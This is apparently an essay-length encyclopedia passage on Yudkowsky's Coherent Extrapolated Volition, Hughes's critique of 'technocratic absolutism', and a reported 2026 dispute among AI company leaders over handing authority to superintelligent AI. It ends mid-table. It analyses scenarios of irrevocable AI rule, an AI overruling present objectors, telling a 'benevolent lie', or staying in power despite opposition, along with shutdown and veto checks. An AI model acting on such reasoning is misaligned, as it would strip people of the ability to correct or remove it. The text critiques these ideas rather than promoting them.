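- **They thought faster.** A person who has planned an elaborate way to reach a banana gets another week to think and finds a simple one. Yudkowsky included thinking more intelligently under this heading.
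- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his decision, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition.
- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them deciding alone.

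The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would also check whether they wanted a particular desire to count, or to replace the procedure with another.

CEV allows for human wishes that don't fit together. In a remark on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of his proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent that outcome and not interfere with the toppings. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) also rejects the idea that CEV needs agreement on every issue, since people already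 live with different preferences without conflict.

Yudkowsky chose this indirect method because he did not trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the right moral principles. He imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who wanted to avoid ruining the future and asked what advice he could give them. Neither side would ever accept the other's values, but both might agree to look past their present opinions and include the whole world. Arbital illustrates the same problem with the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle.

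This is a good argument against fixing today's values forever, but a weaker one for Yudkowsky's particular conditions, since people can disagree about what it means to grow wiser. He admitted that programmers would have to choose a starting definition and different definitions might lead to different final results.

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. People disagree partly because they have different facts, reason badly or act on impulses they would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds between groups would cancel each other out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone would add up. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV suggests all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought or unwanted impulses. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's optimism, but he accepted that humanity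 might not want anything coherent, and he said that the AI must not force an answer in that case.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three terms for what could make an extrapolation unreliable. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

"Spread" is uncertainty about what a person would want. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, no single prediction describes that person's volition. Spread can also come from a future choice that many other decisions depend on, such as what kind of person to become.

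"Muddle" is self-contradiction. A person who would refuse a banana when offered one, and complain about not having one otherwise, has a muddled volition.

"Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to that person as they are now. At a short distance, the person readily agrees after an explanation. At a medium distance, the person agrees only after long education and argument, though the conclusion then seems obvious. At a long distance, the person cannot understand the wish.

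Agreement would be strongest where many people had clear, predictable wishes and few strongly objected. A simple majority would not be enough. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If the predictions became too chaotic, it should leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

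Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about how firmly to build in the rules on agreement and influence. He feared that requiring broad compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design. He left the rules in the text but said they might not belong in the first version of the program, or might belong there only in a form that did not block large changes. The rules therefore describe how he hoped CEV would behave, and they protect a minority less than they first appear to.

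### The checks he proposed

One possible check was a person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was not sure whether his theory would require one. He also wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could refuse to start the system or shut it down before the final launch, but they must not edit the outcome to suit themselves.

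A programmer with unlimited attempts might keep trying until the AI produced a convenient answer. Yudkowsky therefore suggested allowing about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought needing so many attempts would show incompetence.

Even an honest person would find the outcome difficult to judge. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, just as someone from 1800 might have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge might therefore reject moral progress, or might approve something terrible because it seemed sophisticated. The proposal does not require the public to choose the judge.

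Yudkowsky also refused to write a bill of rights into the first version. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add one, and he expected that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He acknowledged "a real possibility" that 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation and might vote to take away the influence of the other 20%. The procedure itself did not rule this out, though the Last Judge could stop it.

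A correspondent with libertarian views asked Yudkowsky why each person should not control only their own future. He answered that a collective process could later choose individual control, whereas an individual process could never change the rules for everyone. If the programmers had set those rules badly, nobody could correct them. He also worried about infants, whose present minds might not want to grow into adults. These are reasons for caution about an irreversible choice, but someone who regards consent as an absolute right can object that his starting point already violates it.

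### A first step, and later a distant goal

In 2004 Yudkowsky presented CEV mainly as a first step to find out what arrangement humanity wanted, which might be a constitution, a legislature, another machine or no machine at all. He also thought CEV could work for a while as a "Nice Place to Live", with a few background rules that everyone could understand, emergency help for humanity and "a breathing space to grow up". Once people's decisions matched their deeper wishes closely enough, their direct votes would replace CEV.

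He considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to an "external god". He thought it silly, and even harmful, to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. But he also wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

CEV was meant to rule temporarily, but people could not end its rule simply by voting against it. It would hand over power, or shut down, when it predicted that people would want this under better conditions. Their present decisions would carry some weight, but a prediction that they would later regret those decisions could outweigh them. If CEV's predictions were wrong, the same error that made it rule badly could also keep it in power.

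In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky still referred readers to his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition. He cited it for what he called the first, last and middle thing he said about friendly AI, which was that programmers must not fill an AI with their own favourite ideas. Some readers believe that he soon disowned coherent extrapolated volition. One made this claim in the comments on *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) and withdrew it after others objected. The 2004 essay does call itself "already obsolete", but Yudkowsky was explaining that he had confused a first step with a place to live.

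He did change his mind about when anyone should try it. The Arbital restatement, apparently from about 2016, recommends a more limited machine first, which would carry out particular tasks and get humanity out of immediate danger. CEV might suit a project's second AI. The restatement also adds a more elaborate check for the case in which most people turn out to be selfish:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV.
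2. It separately works out the CEV of those who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. That result can approve or reject everyone's CEV but cannot edit it.
3. After a rejection, the AI recalculates everyone's CEV without those parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' CEV approves or rejects the new version. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down.

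Weighting a veto by contribution gives the project's supporters more power than the rest of humanity, even though Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The supporters can only block a result, which is much less power than choosing one. Yudkowsky had already allowed the programmers to shut the system down, but he had not proposed weighting a veto in this way.

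A comment under the Arbital article questions whether giving all living people equal weight is an obvious compromise. Rich people might want influence to follow wealth, and others might want the dead or future generations to count. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, who might therefore have reason to resist the plan.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a problem that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. In that method, people bargain over the future, and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand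 the entire future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that CEV was far out of reach for a first attempt at advanced AI, because what people really value was too complicated to teach a machine without making a fatal mistake. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and his colleague Nate Soares still call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values to use. They think it is a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any chosen goal, and because talk of how to use a superintelligence encourages countries to race to build one.

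CEV is also still an incomplete design. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains that there may be several ways to make a mind smarter, and each could give it different wishes. One answer is to use several methods and act only where the results agree, first for each person and then across humanity. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, which does not assume that people's ideas of a good life will ever converge.

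### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people have to decide whether to start a programme that would stop everyone's ageing. This example is invented, but Yudkowsky named ageing as a background rule that he would like to reverse. 45 people support the programme and 55 oppose it. If they were fully informed, 85 would support it and 15 would oppose it. Assuming that none of the original supporters would change their minds, 40 of the 55 opponents would come to support it.

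The programme would lose a vote held today. Suppose the group first holds a year of public debate, which persuades 20 of the 40 people who could change their minds. The programme then wins by 65 to 35. Six converts would be enough to win, but the debate has to persuade actual people.

| Procedure | Wishes that count | Result | Present opponents overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote today | What people want now | 45 for, 55 against; no programme | None |
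| Vote after debate | What people want after hearing the arguments | 65 for, 35 against; programme starts | 35 who still object |
| CEV | What the AI predicts people would want under better conditions | 85 for, 15 against; programme may start | All 55, including 40 who would agree if informed |

For simplicity, the table assumes that full information is the only condition that matters. The other three conditions could raise or lower the figure of 85.

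If CEV starts the programme, it overrules 40 people because of what they themselves would supposedly want, and the other 15, who refuse now and would still refuse if fully informed, because of what other people would want. A vote after debate also overrules those 15, but they have had a chance to persuade their neighbours and can campaign to reverse the result. If the treatment were optional, nobody would have to stop ageing, and the objectors would lose much less under either procedure.

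The treatment of the 40 troubles critics of CEV most. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises CEV for putting an imagined ideal state ahead of the preferences that people actually express. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) went further and compared CEV with Marxist-Leninist claims about the Party and the general will. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also warns that the AI might start the programme without telling people the truth if it predicted that better-informed people would approve of a benevolent lie.

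Yudkowsky did not set a percentage at which CEV should act, so a predicted majority of 85 does not settle the matter. Under the rules in his 2004 essay, several things could make the AI hold back:

- Its prediction could have too much spread. Yudkowsky thought that 99% confidence in a figure between 78% and 82% might be good enough. An estimate anywhere from 40 to 95 supporters out of 100 would not be.
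- The 85 could be muddled. They might want to live longer but also be unhappy in a society where nobody grew old.
- Their support could appear only at a long distance, for reasons that none of the 100 could understand today.
- The 15 could object strongly and clearly, while the 85 cared only a little.
- A Last Judge could reject the outcome.

Another possibility is that the 40, when fully informed, would support the programme but still want nobody to impose it on them before they had agreed. If most people felt this way, CEV should explain the programme and wait for a vote. Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for ordinary human relations. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for a superintelligence because he thought it could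 predict people far better than any politician, and that obeying a fatal wish could amount to murder. Whether the exception is safe depends on how anyone could check those predictions while the people concerned still objected.

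## The charge of technocratic absolutism

In his January 2010 essay "Liberal Democracy vs. Technocratic Absolutism", Hughes argued that letting a superintelligence overrule people for their own good revived an old excuse for dictatorship. He used "technocratic absolutism" to mean unchecked rule by those who supposedly know people's interests better than the people do. The essay was part of a series that traced transhumanists' quarrels back to the Enlightenment.

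He accepted that most transhumanists were liberal democrats, but warned that arguments for government by benign superintelligent beings "recapitulate arguments for totalitarianism from the French Revolution through Marxist-Leninism". Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism*, a blog post from the same month, quotes this warning.

### Liberty and the enlightened monarch

Hughes began with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. As he summarised it, free people generally pursue their own interests better than anyone else could for them, so a society that leaves them free grows richer and more intelligent. Open debate and equal political rights make sure everybody's interests count.

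Other thinkers whom Hughes placed in the Enlightenment trusted people less. Thomas Hobbes thought that only an absolute state could prevent a war of all against all. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species. Spinoza wrote that reason did not guide the masses. Many philosophers therefore put their hopes in an enlightened despot, a monarch who claimed the right to rule because he served his people's interests. It also seemed much easier to persuade a king to reorganise society than to persuade a population of peasants, who would supposedly become reasonable once they lived under reasonable institutions.

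Some absolute monarchs used their power to make reforms. Frederick II of Prussia promoted religious tolerance, and Joseph II of Austria curbed the Catholic Church and abolished serfdom. Prussia did not abolish serfdom until 1807, two decades after Frederick's death, although Hughes credits Frederick with abolishing it. Frederick depended on the landowning nobles, who served as his army's officers. A human despot can reform only as far as his supporters will let him. A superintelligence might need no supporters, so it could do more good or more harm than Frederick did.

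Hughes traced the idea through later centuries. Napoleon opened schools, promoted people on merit and rationalised French law, and Hughes saw modernising dictators down to Vladimir Putin as Napoleon's successors. French and British colonisers said they were bringing progress to backward peoples. Even the American founders feared "mobocracy" and designed the separation of powers to restrain it. Hughes could have added Mill, who thought despotism legitimate over peoples he called barbarians if it improved them.

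Charles Rubin, writing on a blog of The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, thought Hughes had missed the point of this history. He argued that liberal thinkers had to address whoever held power, and that preferring an enlightened despot to an unenlightened one did not mean they favoured despotism. Monarchs who adopted liberal reforms also made their own positions harder to defend. Rubin argued that rule by a superintelligence would not undermine itself in this way, because its supporters meant it to be universal and permanent. This description does not quite fit CEV, which Yudkowsky meant to be temporary, but Rubin was right that the subjects of such a machine would lack the usual means of outgrowing its rule.

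### The argument Hughes attributed to Singularitarians

Hughes spread the reasoning over several paragraphs and quotations. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People often misjudge their own interests, as individuals and as voters, because bias distorts their thinking.
2. A superintelligence would know those interests better than they do.
3. People could trust it to serve them, because it would have none of the selfish drives that evolution gave human rulers.
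4. People should therefore give up governing themselves and hand their affairs to such a machine as soon as they can.

The fourth statement does not follow from the other three. A doctor may know better than a patient what would cure her, and may care only about her health, but still needs her consent to operate. The argument also needs the premise that knowing and serving people's interests gives someone the right to rule them.

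Hughes described Yudkowsky's view of voters fairly accurately. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) told a mailing list that there was "no divine right of democracy". He wrote that democracy had known bugs, which would be fatal in Singularity scenarios. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. A year later, in his essay on CEV, he called direct voting a bad idea because people's decisions did not match their deeper wishes. The remark about direct voting is broader than the 2003 message, which is about whether elected politicians could cope with one extraordinary event, a narrower complaint than the one Hughes attributed to him.

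Hughes thought people could get better at governing themselves, though he complained of popular ignorance and superstition, the failure of health care reform in the United States and the collapse of climate negotiations. He expected cognitive enhancement, AI assistants and electronic communication to help ordinary citizens understand and pursue their interests, and he thought better-informed citizens would make democracy stronger. A simpler reply is that democracy does not require voters to know what is best. People who could never design a good health system can still notice that a government has made them worse off, and vote it out.

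The second premise needs more support than Hughes's opponents gave it. Yudkowsky had listed advantages that a machine would have over a brain. The machine could read and rewrite its own state, add hardware, and work from code it understood. These advantages are reasons to expect a machine to improve itself, but they do not show that it would understand what is good for a particular person.

Hughes's opponents relied on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to answer this charge. Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, argued that a perfect version of CEV would produce the same kind of world whoever built it, because it would draw its values from people's own minds. Anyone convinced that their favourite political system was best for everyone should therefore be happy to see such an AI built, since it would adopt that system if they were right. It would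 also stay mostly out of human affairs if that was best for humanity.

Hughes quoted Sotala's description of CEV but not this last point, which counts against calling the result a dictatorship.

Sotala's promise of neutrality has two weaknesses. It applies only to a perfect version of the AI, and Sotala admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what programmers should try to build. It also treats every political conviction as a prediction about what would work best. Some people believe that a nation has the right to govern itself even if it does so badly. That belief is not a prediction the AI could confirm, and these people would lose self-government if the AI took over, even if it governed well.

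Hughes's account is least accurate about the conclusion. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want CEV to give emergency help, not to do its work or decide its future. He cited the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots keep people safe by taking away their liberty, as an example of a future that humanity had lost. But he was casual about who could act for humanity. When a correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked why people should accept an alien gift instead of improving themselves, he answered that the institute's programmers and donors were human and meant to fix things, so this was humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level". Humanity had not chosen those programmers or donors and could not dismiss them.

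### False consciousness and the vanguard party

Marxists use the term "false consciousness" for a mistaken view of their own interests that people absorb from the society that exploits them. Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would demand better pay but would not become socialists, so a disciplined party of revolutionaries, the vanguard, had to lead them. The party could then claim to express the workers' real will even when workers went on strike against it.

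Hughes thought that Yudkowsky and his followers repeated this theory without realising it. In his comparison, the superintelligence takes the place of the party, and the masses, who do not know their true interests, can discover them only by submitting to "the tutelage of the scientific dictatorship".

Both theories let a ruler dismiss a protest as ignorance, so the protest need not count against the ruler's claim to know what the protester really wants. Yudkowsky's plan to hand power back once people were wise enough does not remove this resemblance, because Marxists also expected the state to wither away once people no longer needed it.

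In other ways they are very different. The party claimed that a minority should lead because it understood history better than everyone else. But when Atkins suggested that a few rare people might have better goals than the majority, Yudkowsky said that giving wiser people more weight smacked of disenfranchisement. He said that if programmers wrote their own definition of wisdom into the machine and used it to pick leaders, they would be "taking over the world by proxy".

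The party also knew in advance that its answer was socialism, whereas Yudkowsky did not want the builders of CEV to guess what it would decide. He tried to stop others from guessing too. Under a rule that was partly a joke, members of the institute's SL4 mailing list had to donate $10 to argue for 48 hours about what kind of world CEV would create, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity. He said the speculation was fun but distracted people from technical work, and he let anyone point out problems for free.

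Hughes's comparison is therefore unfair to Yudkowsky's intentions, but more useful as a warning about failure. If CEV went wrong, people outside the project would find it very hard to tell whether its account of humanity's will was true, just as Soviet citizens could not check the party's claim to speak for them.

### The "pure code" argument

Dictators usually claim to be benevolent, and history gives people good reason to doubt them. Michael Anissimov, in a 2007 defence of CEV that Hughes quotes at length, argued that this evidence does not apply to AI because every ruler in history has been human. Among our ancestors, those who used power to reward allies and punish enemies left more descendants, so people tend to abuse power even when they do not plan to. Programmers could build an AI without any selfish motives, which could make it immune to corruption. He added that large differences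 in power would be hard to avoid anyway, as technology produced beings with very different abilities.

Hughes summarised Anissimov as saying that AI despotism would be "completely trustworthy" and that only a godlike AI could be trusted with total power. In the passage Hughes quotes, Anissimov made the weaker claim that AIs "can be immune", which leaves open whether a particular AI would be.

Sotala answered a related worry, that a superintelligence would resent its makers' influence and remove it. Parents did not choose to love their children, but they do not want to get rid of that love just because it came from outside them. People resent control for evolutionary reasons, and those reasons need not apply to a designed mind.

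In his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Hughes had already replied to what he called the claim that "the code is pure". Vernor Vinge had suggested that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". Hughes answered that scientists were also starting to find the causes of violence and lack of empathy in humans, so perhaps people could purify humans too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only machines can rule well, but somebody would have to decide which human motives are impure. Hughes himself raised the danger of thought police in the same talk.

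Hughes's other example concerned what purity would mean. In a well-known test, a train is about to hit five children. By Hughes's figures, about 90% of people would press a button to send it towards one person instead, but about 90% would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Some people with brain damage lack this reluctance and would push him. They consistently apply the single rule of saving the most lives, and Hughes said he would not want to stand next to one of them on a bridge. An AI with no selfish motives could still be dangerous if it followed an unselfish principle too far.

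Anissimov's explanation of corruption is also incomplete. If Omohundro was right that resources and protection help with nearly every goal, a machine might hold on to power without any inherited greed. Unselfish rulers can also do great damage if nobody can tell them they are wrong. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Blackford (2011), *James Hughes*, an Australian philosopher's blog post about Hughes's essay, arguing that rulers convinced their ideas are correct stop information from reaching them and see no need for limits.

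The evolutionary argument shows that we cannot conclude that power would corrupt a machine just because it corrupted Napoleon. But the argument gives no positive reason to trust any machine that someone might actually build, and it assumes that programmers can choose a machine's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that nobody can do this reliably. The institute's successor has thus abandoned the premise that Hughes most wanted to attack, at least for AI built with present methods.

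### Arguing with your own extrapolated volition

To show that the plan left no room for dissent, Hughes quoted from the questions and answers at the end of Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Philip Sutton had asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the CEV. Yudkowsky replied, "Imagine the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition", and added that such arguing was also dangerous and harmful. Hughes ended the quotation partway through the next sentence.

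In its original context, the line is about a person's *own* extrapolated volition, meaning what that person would want after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky then described someone inventing reasons to reject a good answer, in words that Hughes left out. He did not turn to disagreement with humanity's combined volition, which Sutton had asked about, until the next paragraph.

Yudkowsky listed several reasons why he might himself disagree with a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): he might have missed something, his own volition might differ from everyone else's, he might be "an ornery guy", or the extrapolation might be wrong. In the same text, he wrote that a CEV would have no moral authority, and that he needed to make his own decisions so that someday he could "grow up and vote".

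Hughes misread the line as evidence that people would have to submit their judgement to the machine. Yudkowsky expected them to keep their own opinions and thought it foolish to treat CEV as a god. Hughes's criticism was stronger on the question of power, because people who disagreed with the machine still could not vote it out.

The last paragraph of the same answer would have supported Hughes's charge much better. Yudkowsky guessed that people would suffer if CEV argued with them "or even display[ed] its internal reasoning process", because they might start asking it for answers instead of inventing their own philosophies. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help", in order to protect people's independence. But citizens need to know why a government acted before they can show that it was mistaken, and a machine that did not disclose its reasoning would be very hard to hold to account.

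### Was Hughes a lukewarm democrat?

After listing democracy's recent failures, Hughes wrote that he too would be tempted by "the enlightened despotism of HAL or Khan Noonien Singh" if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward. HAL is the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Khan is a genetically engineered tyrant in *Star Trek*. Hughes looked forward to new forms of government that would satisfy his values better than existing democracies did, but he wrote that "for now" transhumanists should work through liberal democracy. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford called the essay important but "a bit inconclusive".

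In The New Atlantis, Rubin called Hughes a "lukewarm defender" of democracy who almost seemed to be yearning for someone to convince him. Rubin thought Hughes valued democracy mainly as a convenient base from which to transform humanity. He quoted Alexis de Tocqueville's prediction of a mild despotism that would look after its citizens' pleasures and security, and spare them "the trouble of thinking and the pain of living". Rubin thought many transhumanists would welcome that offer.

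Hughes's IEET colleague Munkittrick (2010) defended him in *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*, arguing that "If I could convince myself" meant that Hughes had tried to find a justification for despotism and failed. Adam Keiper, an editor at the journal's blog, had replied that readers expect an author's most deeply felt conclusions in the last paragraph. Munkittrick also complained that Rubin had answered an essay against despots by quoting a passage about how bad despots are, without explaining what would be bad about a machine in particular.

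Munkittrick is right about the disputed sentence. It is conditional, its two despots are villains, and the paragraph ends by choosing democracy. But this does not answer Rubin's other criticism. Hughes had defended liberty by arguing that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. If a machine knew those interests better, that defence would fail, and Hughes would need to say why people should govern themselves anyway. He could have based an answer on bodily autonomy and freedom of thought, which he also called core values, "not to be lightly trumped" by corporate power or state plans to improve people. But he did not develop this into a case for self-government that would hold even if a wiser ruler appeared.

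A supporter of the Singularity Institute commented under Munkittrick's article that the journal was treating Hughes the same way Hughes had treated the institute. The comparison is fair, because each critic picked out a striking sentence and left out nearby text that softened it.

Tocqueville's passage is also a good test for CEV. He wrote that the despotism he feared would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it tried to keep them in childhood. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to give humanity time to grow up, so he intended the kind of authority that Tocqueville excused. But children normally come of age at a date their parents cannot postpone, whereas CEV itself would determine when humanity was ready.

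### Advice, delegation, paternalism and irrevocable rule

A powerful AI could have at least four relationships with the people it affects, but both sides often wrote as if people had to choose between governing themselves and handing everything to a machine. The examples in the table are invented.

| Relationship | Who decides | Can people take the power back? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person, who can ignore the machine | They never gave it up | An app suggests a route |
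| Revocable delegation | The machine, within limits people have set | Yes, by a process it cannot block | Software runs a city's traffic lights until the council switches it off |
| Paternalism | The machine, against a person's present wish and for that person's own good | Sometimes | A car refuses to start because its owner is tired |
| Irrevocable rule | The machine | No | Nobody can vote out or shut down a superintelligence |

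Paternalistic power may or may not be revocable. A parliament that makes people wear seat belts is paternalistic, but voters can have the law repealed. An irrevocable ruler might leave people free to do almost anything and step in only to prevent wars, but its subjects would still depend on its continued restraint.

CEV would be paternalistic whenever it overruled people for their own good. At first its programmers could revoke it, though no one else could. But Yudkowsky thought that someone must eventually make the last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". He expected humanity's volition to add a bill of rights, which might then bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". Hughes's word "absolutism" fits this stage, when people could no longer withdraw the machine's authority. It does not fit advice or ordinary delegation, and Hughes was willing to let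 accountable governments use very powerful AI.

Limiting an AI to giving advice might be hard. Sotala imagined two rival companies or nations, each with an AI that only advised. Whichever let its AI act alone could respond faster, because it would not have to wait for people to approve each step, so both would be strongly tempted to allow it. Sotala added that some people would prefer an independent AI on principle, since an obedient one would also serve a malicious owner.

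Competition could also make delegation irrevocable in practice. A government might keep the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its defences, but never dare to do so while a rival's AI was still running. This is a good reason to doubt that a formal off switch is enough, but a much weaker reason to accept machine rule, because the two rivals could also agree on limits and check that both kept to them.

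### The November 2026 dispute

Sixteen years after Hughes's essay, leaders of the largest AI companies had a similar argument in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The article also mentioned a slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

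The reasoning Mills described is close to the argument Hughes had attributed to Singularitarians. Once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, when statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

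A passenger who lets a self-driving car drive has delegated a task and can take the wheel again or buy a different car. A law banning human driving would be paternalistic if it were meant to protect drivers from themselves, but would have an ordinary public justification if it were meant to protect pedestrians. Voters would still control either law. The safety record of self-driving cars therefore supports delegating a task whose success people can measure, but it is little evidence for giving a machine authority that nobody can withdraw.

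Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which call for different judgements:

- In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", he said, people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. This is delegation if a hospital can overrule or replace the system, and he did not say that it should lose that power.
- He expected AI systems to lead research projects and give orders to human researchers. Those researchers would have a machine as their boss, but could presumably resign.
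- He said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. A state can delegate this power and try to take it back, but the people whom the weapons attack have not agreed to anything. The reason he gave is also the kind of competition that worried Sotala.
- In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles "derived from human values". This comes closest to government, and it resembles CEV in taking the machine's standards from humanity. It would be compatible with democracy only if people could change the principles.

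Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Other leaders objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that they did not always think it would be good. Anissimov and Sotala had also mixed predictions about machines' power with arguments in favour of it. Critics of both generations have tended to treat the predictions as wishes.

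Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, and said that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He thus rejected the idea that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. His defence of self-government is firmer than the one Hughes drew from Mill, because it would still apply if the machine did know better.

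He also separated AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses that threatened jobs. The distinction works well for cancer drugs but less well for public administration, where deciding who receives a benefit, a hospital bed or a prison sentence is both part of governing and a task that AI could complete from start to finish. For such decisions, whether the people affected can appeal and whether an elected government can remove the system matter more than this distinction.

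Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks show that he favours extensive delegation, but not that he wants irrevocable rule. The reported views of some of his staff are closer to what Hughes feared, though "safely" handing over authority could mean keeping a way to take it back. The old slide is poor evidence on this point because it is unclear from its slogan, about a god that rules from inside a box, who controls the box.

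Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and its critics ran competing companies. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The companies' stated positions were quite similar. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei said he opposed it too.

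People could still lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters would then keep the legal right to withdraw power from machines but would not know when to use it. Amodei argued that people must supervise AI that helps to build its successors, because its abilities might otherwise grow faster than anyone could control. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90% of its code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. This delegation remains revocable as long as Anthropic's engineers can check the code and could manage without Claude.

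## Dale Carrico's argument that futurist language undermines democracy

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and an IEET fellow from 2004 to 2008, argued that the way futurists talk about technology makes democratic decisions harder, even when the speakers are sincere democrats. His charge differs from Hughes's accusation that Singularitarians were repeating an old argument for despotism. Carrico developed his argument in long, sarcastic posts on his blog, Amor Mundi, and later in an academic essay. He often called his opponents "Robot Cultists", a label that a writer in The New Atlantis thought made him sound as insular as they were.

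### How ordinary aims become godlike ones

Carrico opposed what he called "superlativity", meaning talk that turns ordinary technical aims into godlike ones. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), he wrote that few people would deny that technology brings sweeping change. But he objected when people treated technology as a force with its own direction and looked to it for what others seek in religion, such as a deeper meaning or an end to alienation.

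In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched each of three powers that theologians attribute to God with a futurist hope, and each hope with a worldly aim that he thought it displaced. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) gave examples of the practical questions that get overlooked.

| Power of God | Futurist hope | Worldly aim | Practical questions |
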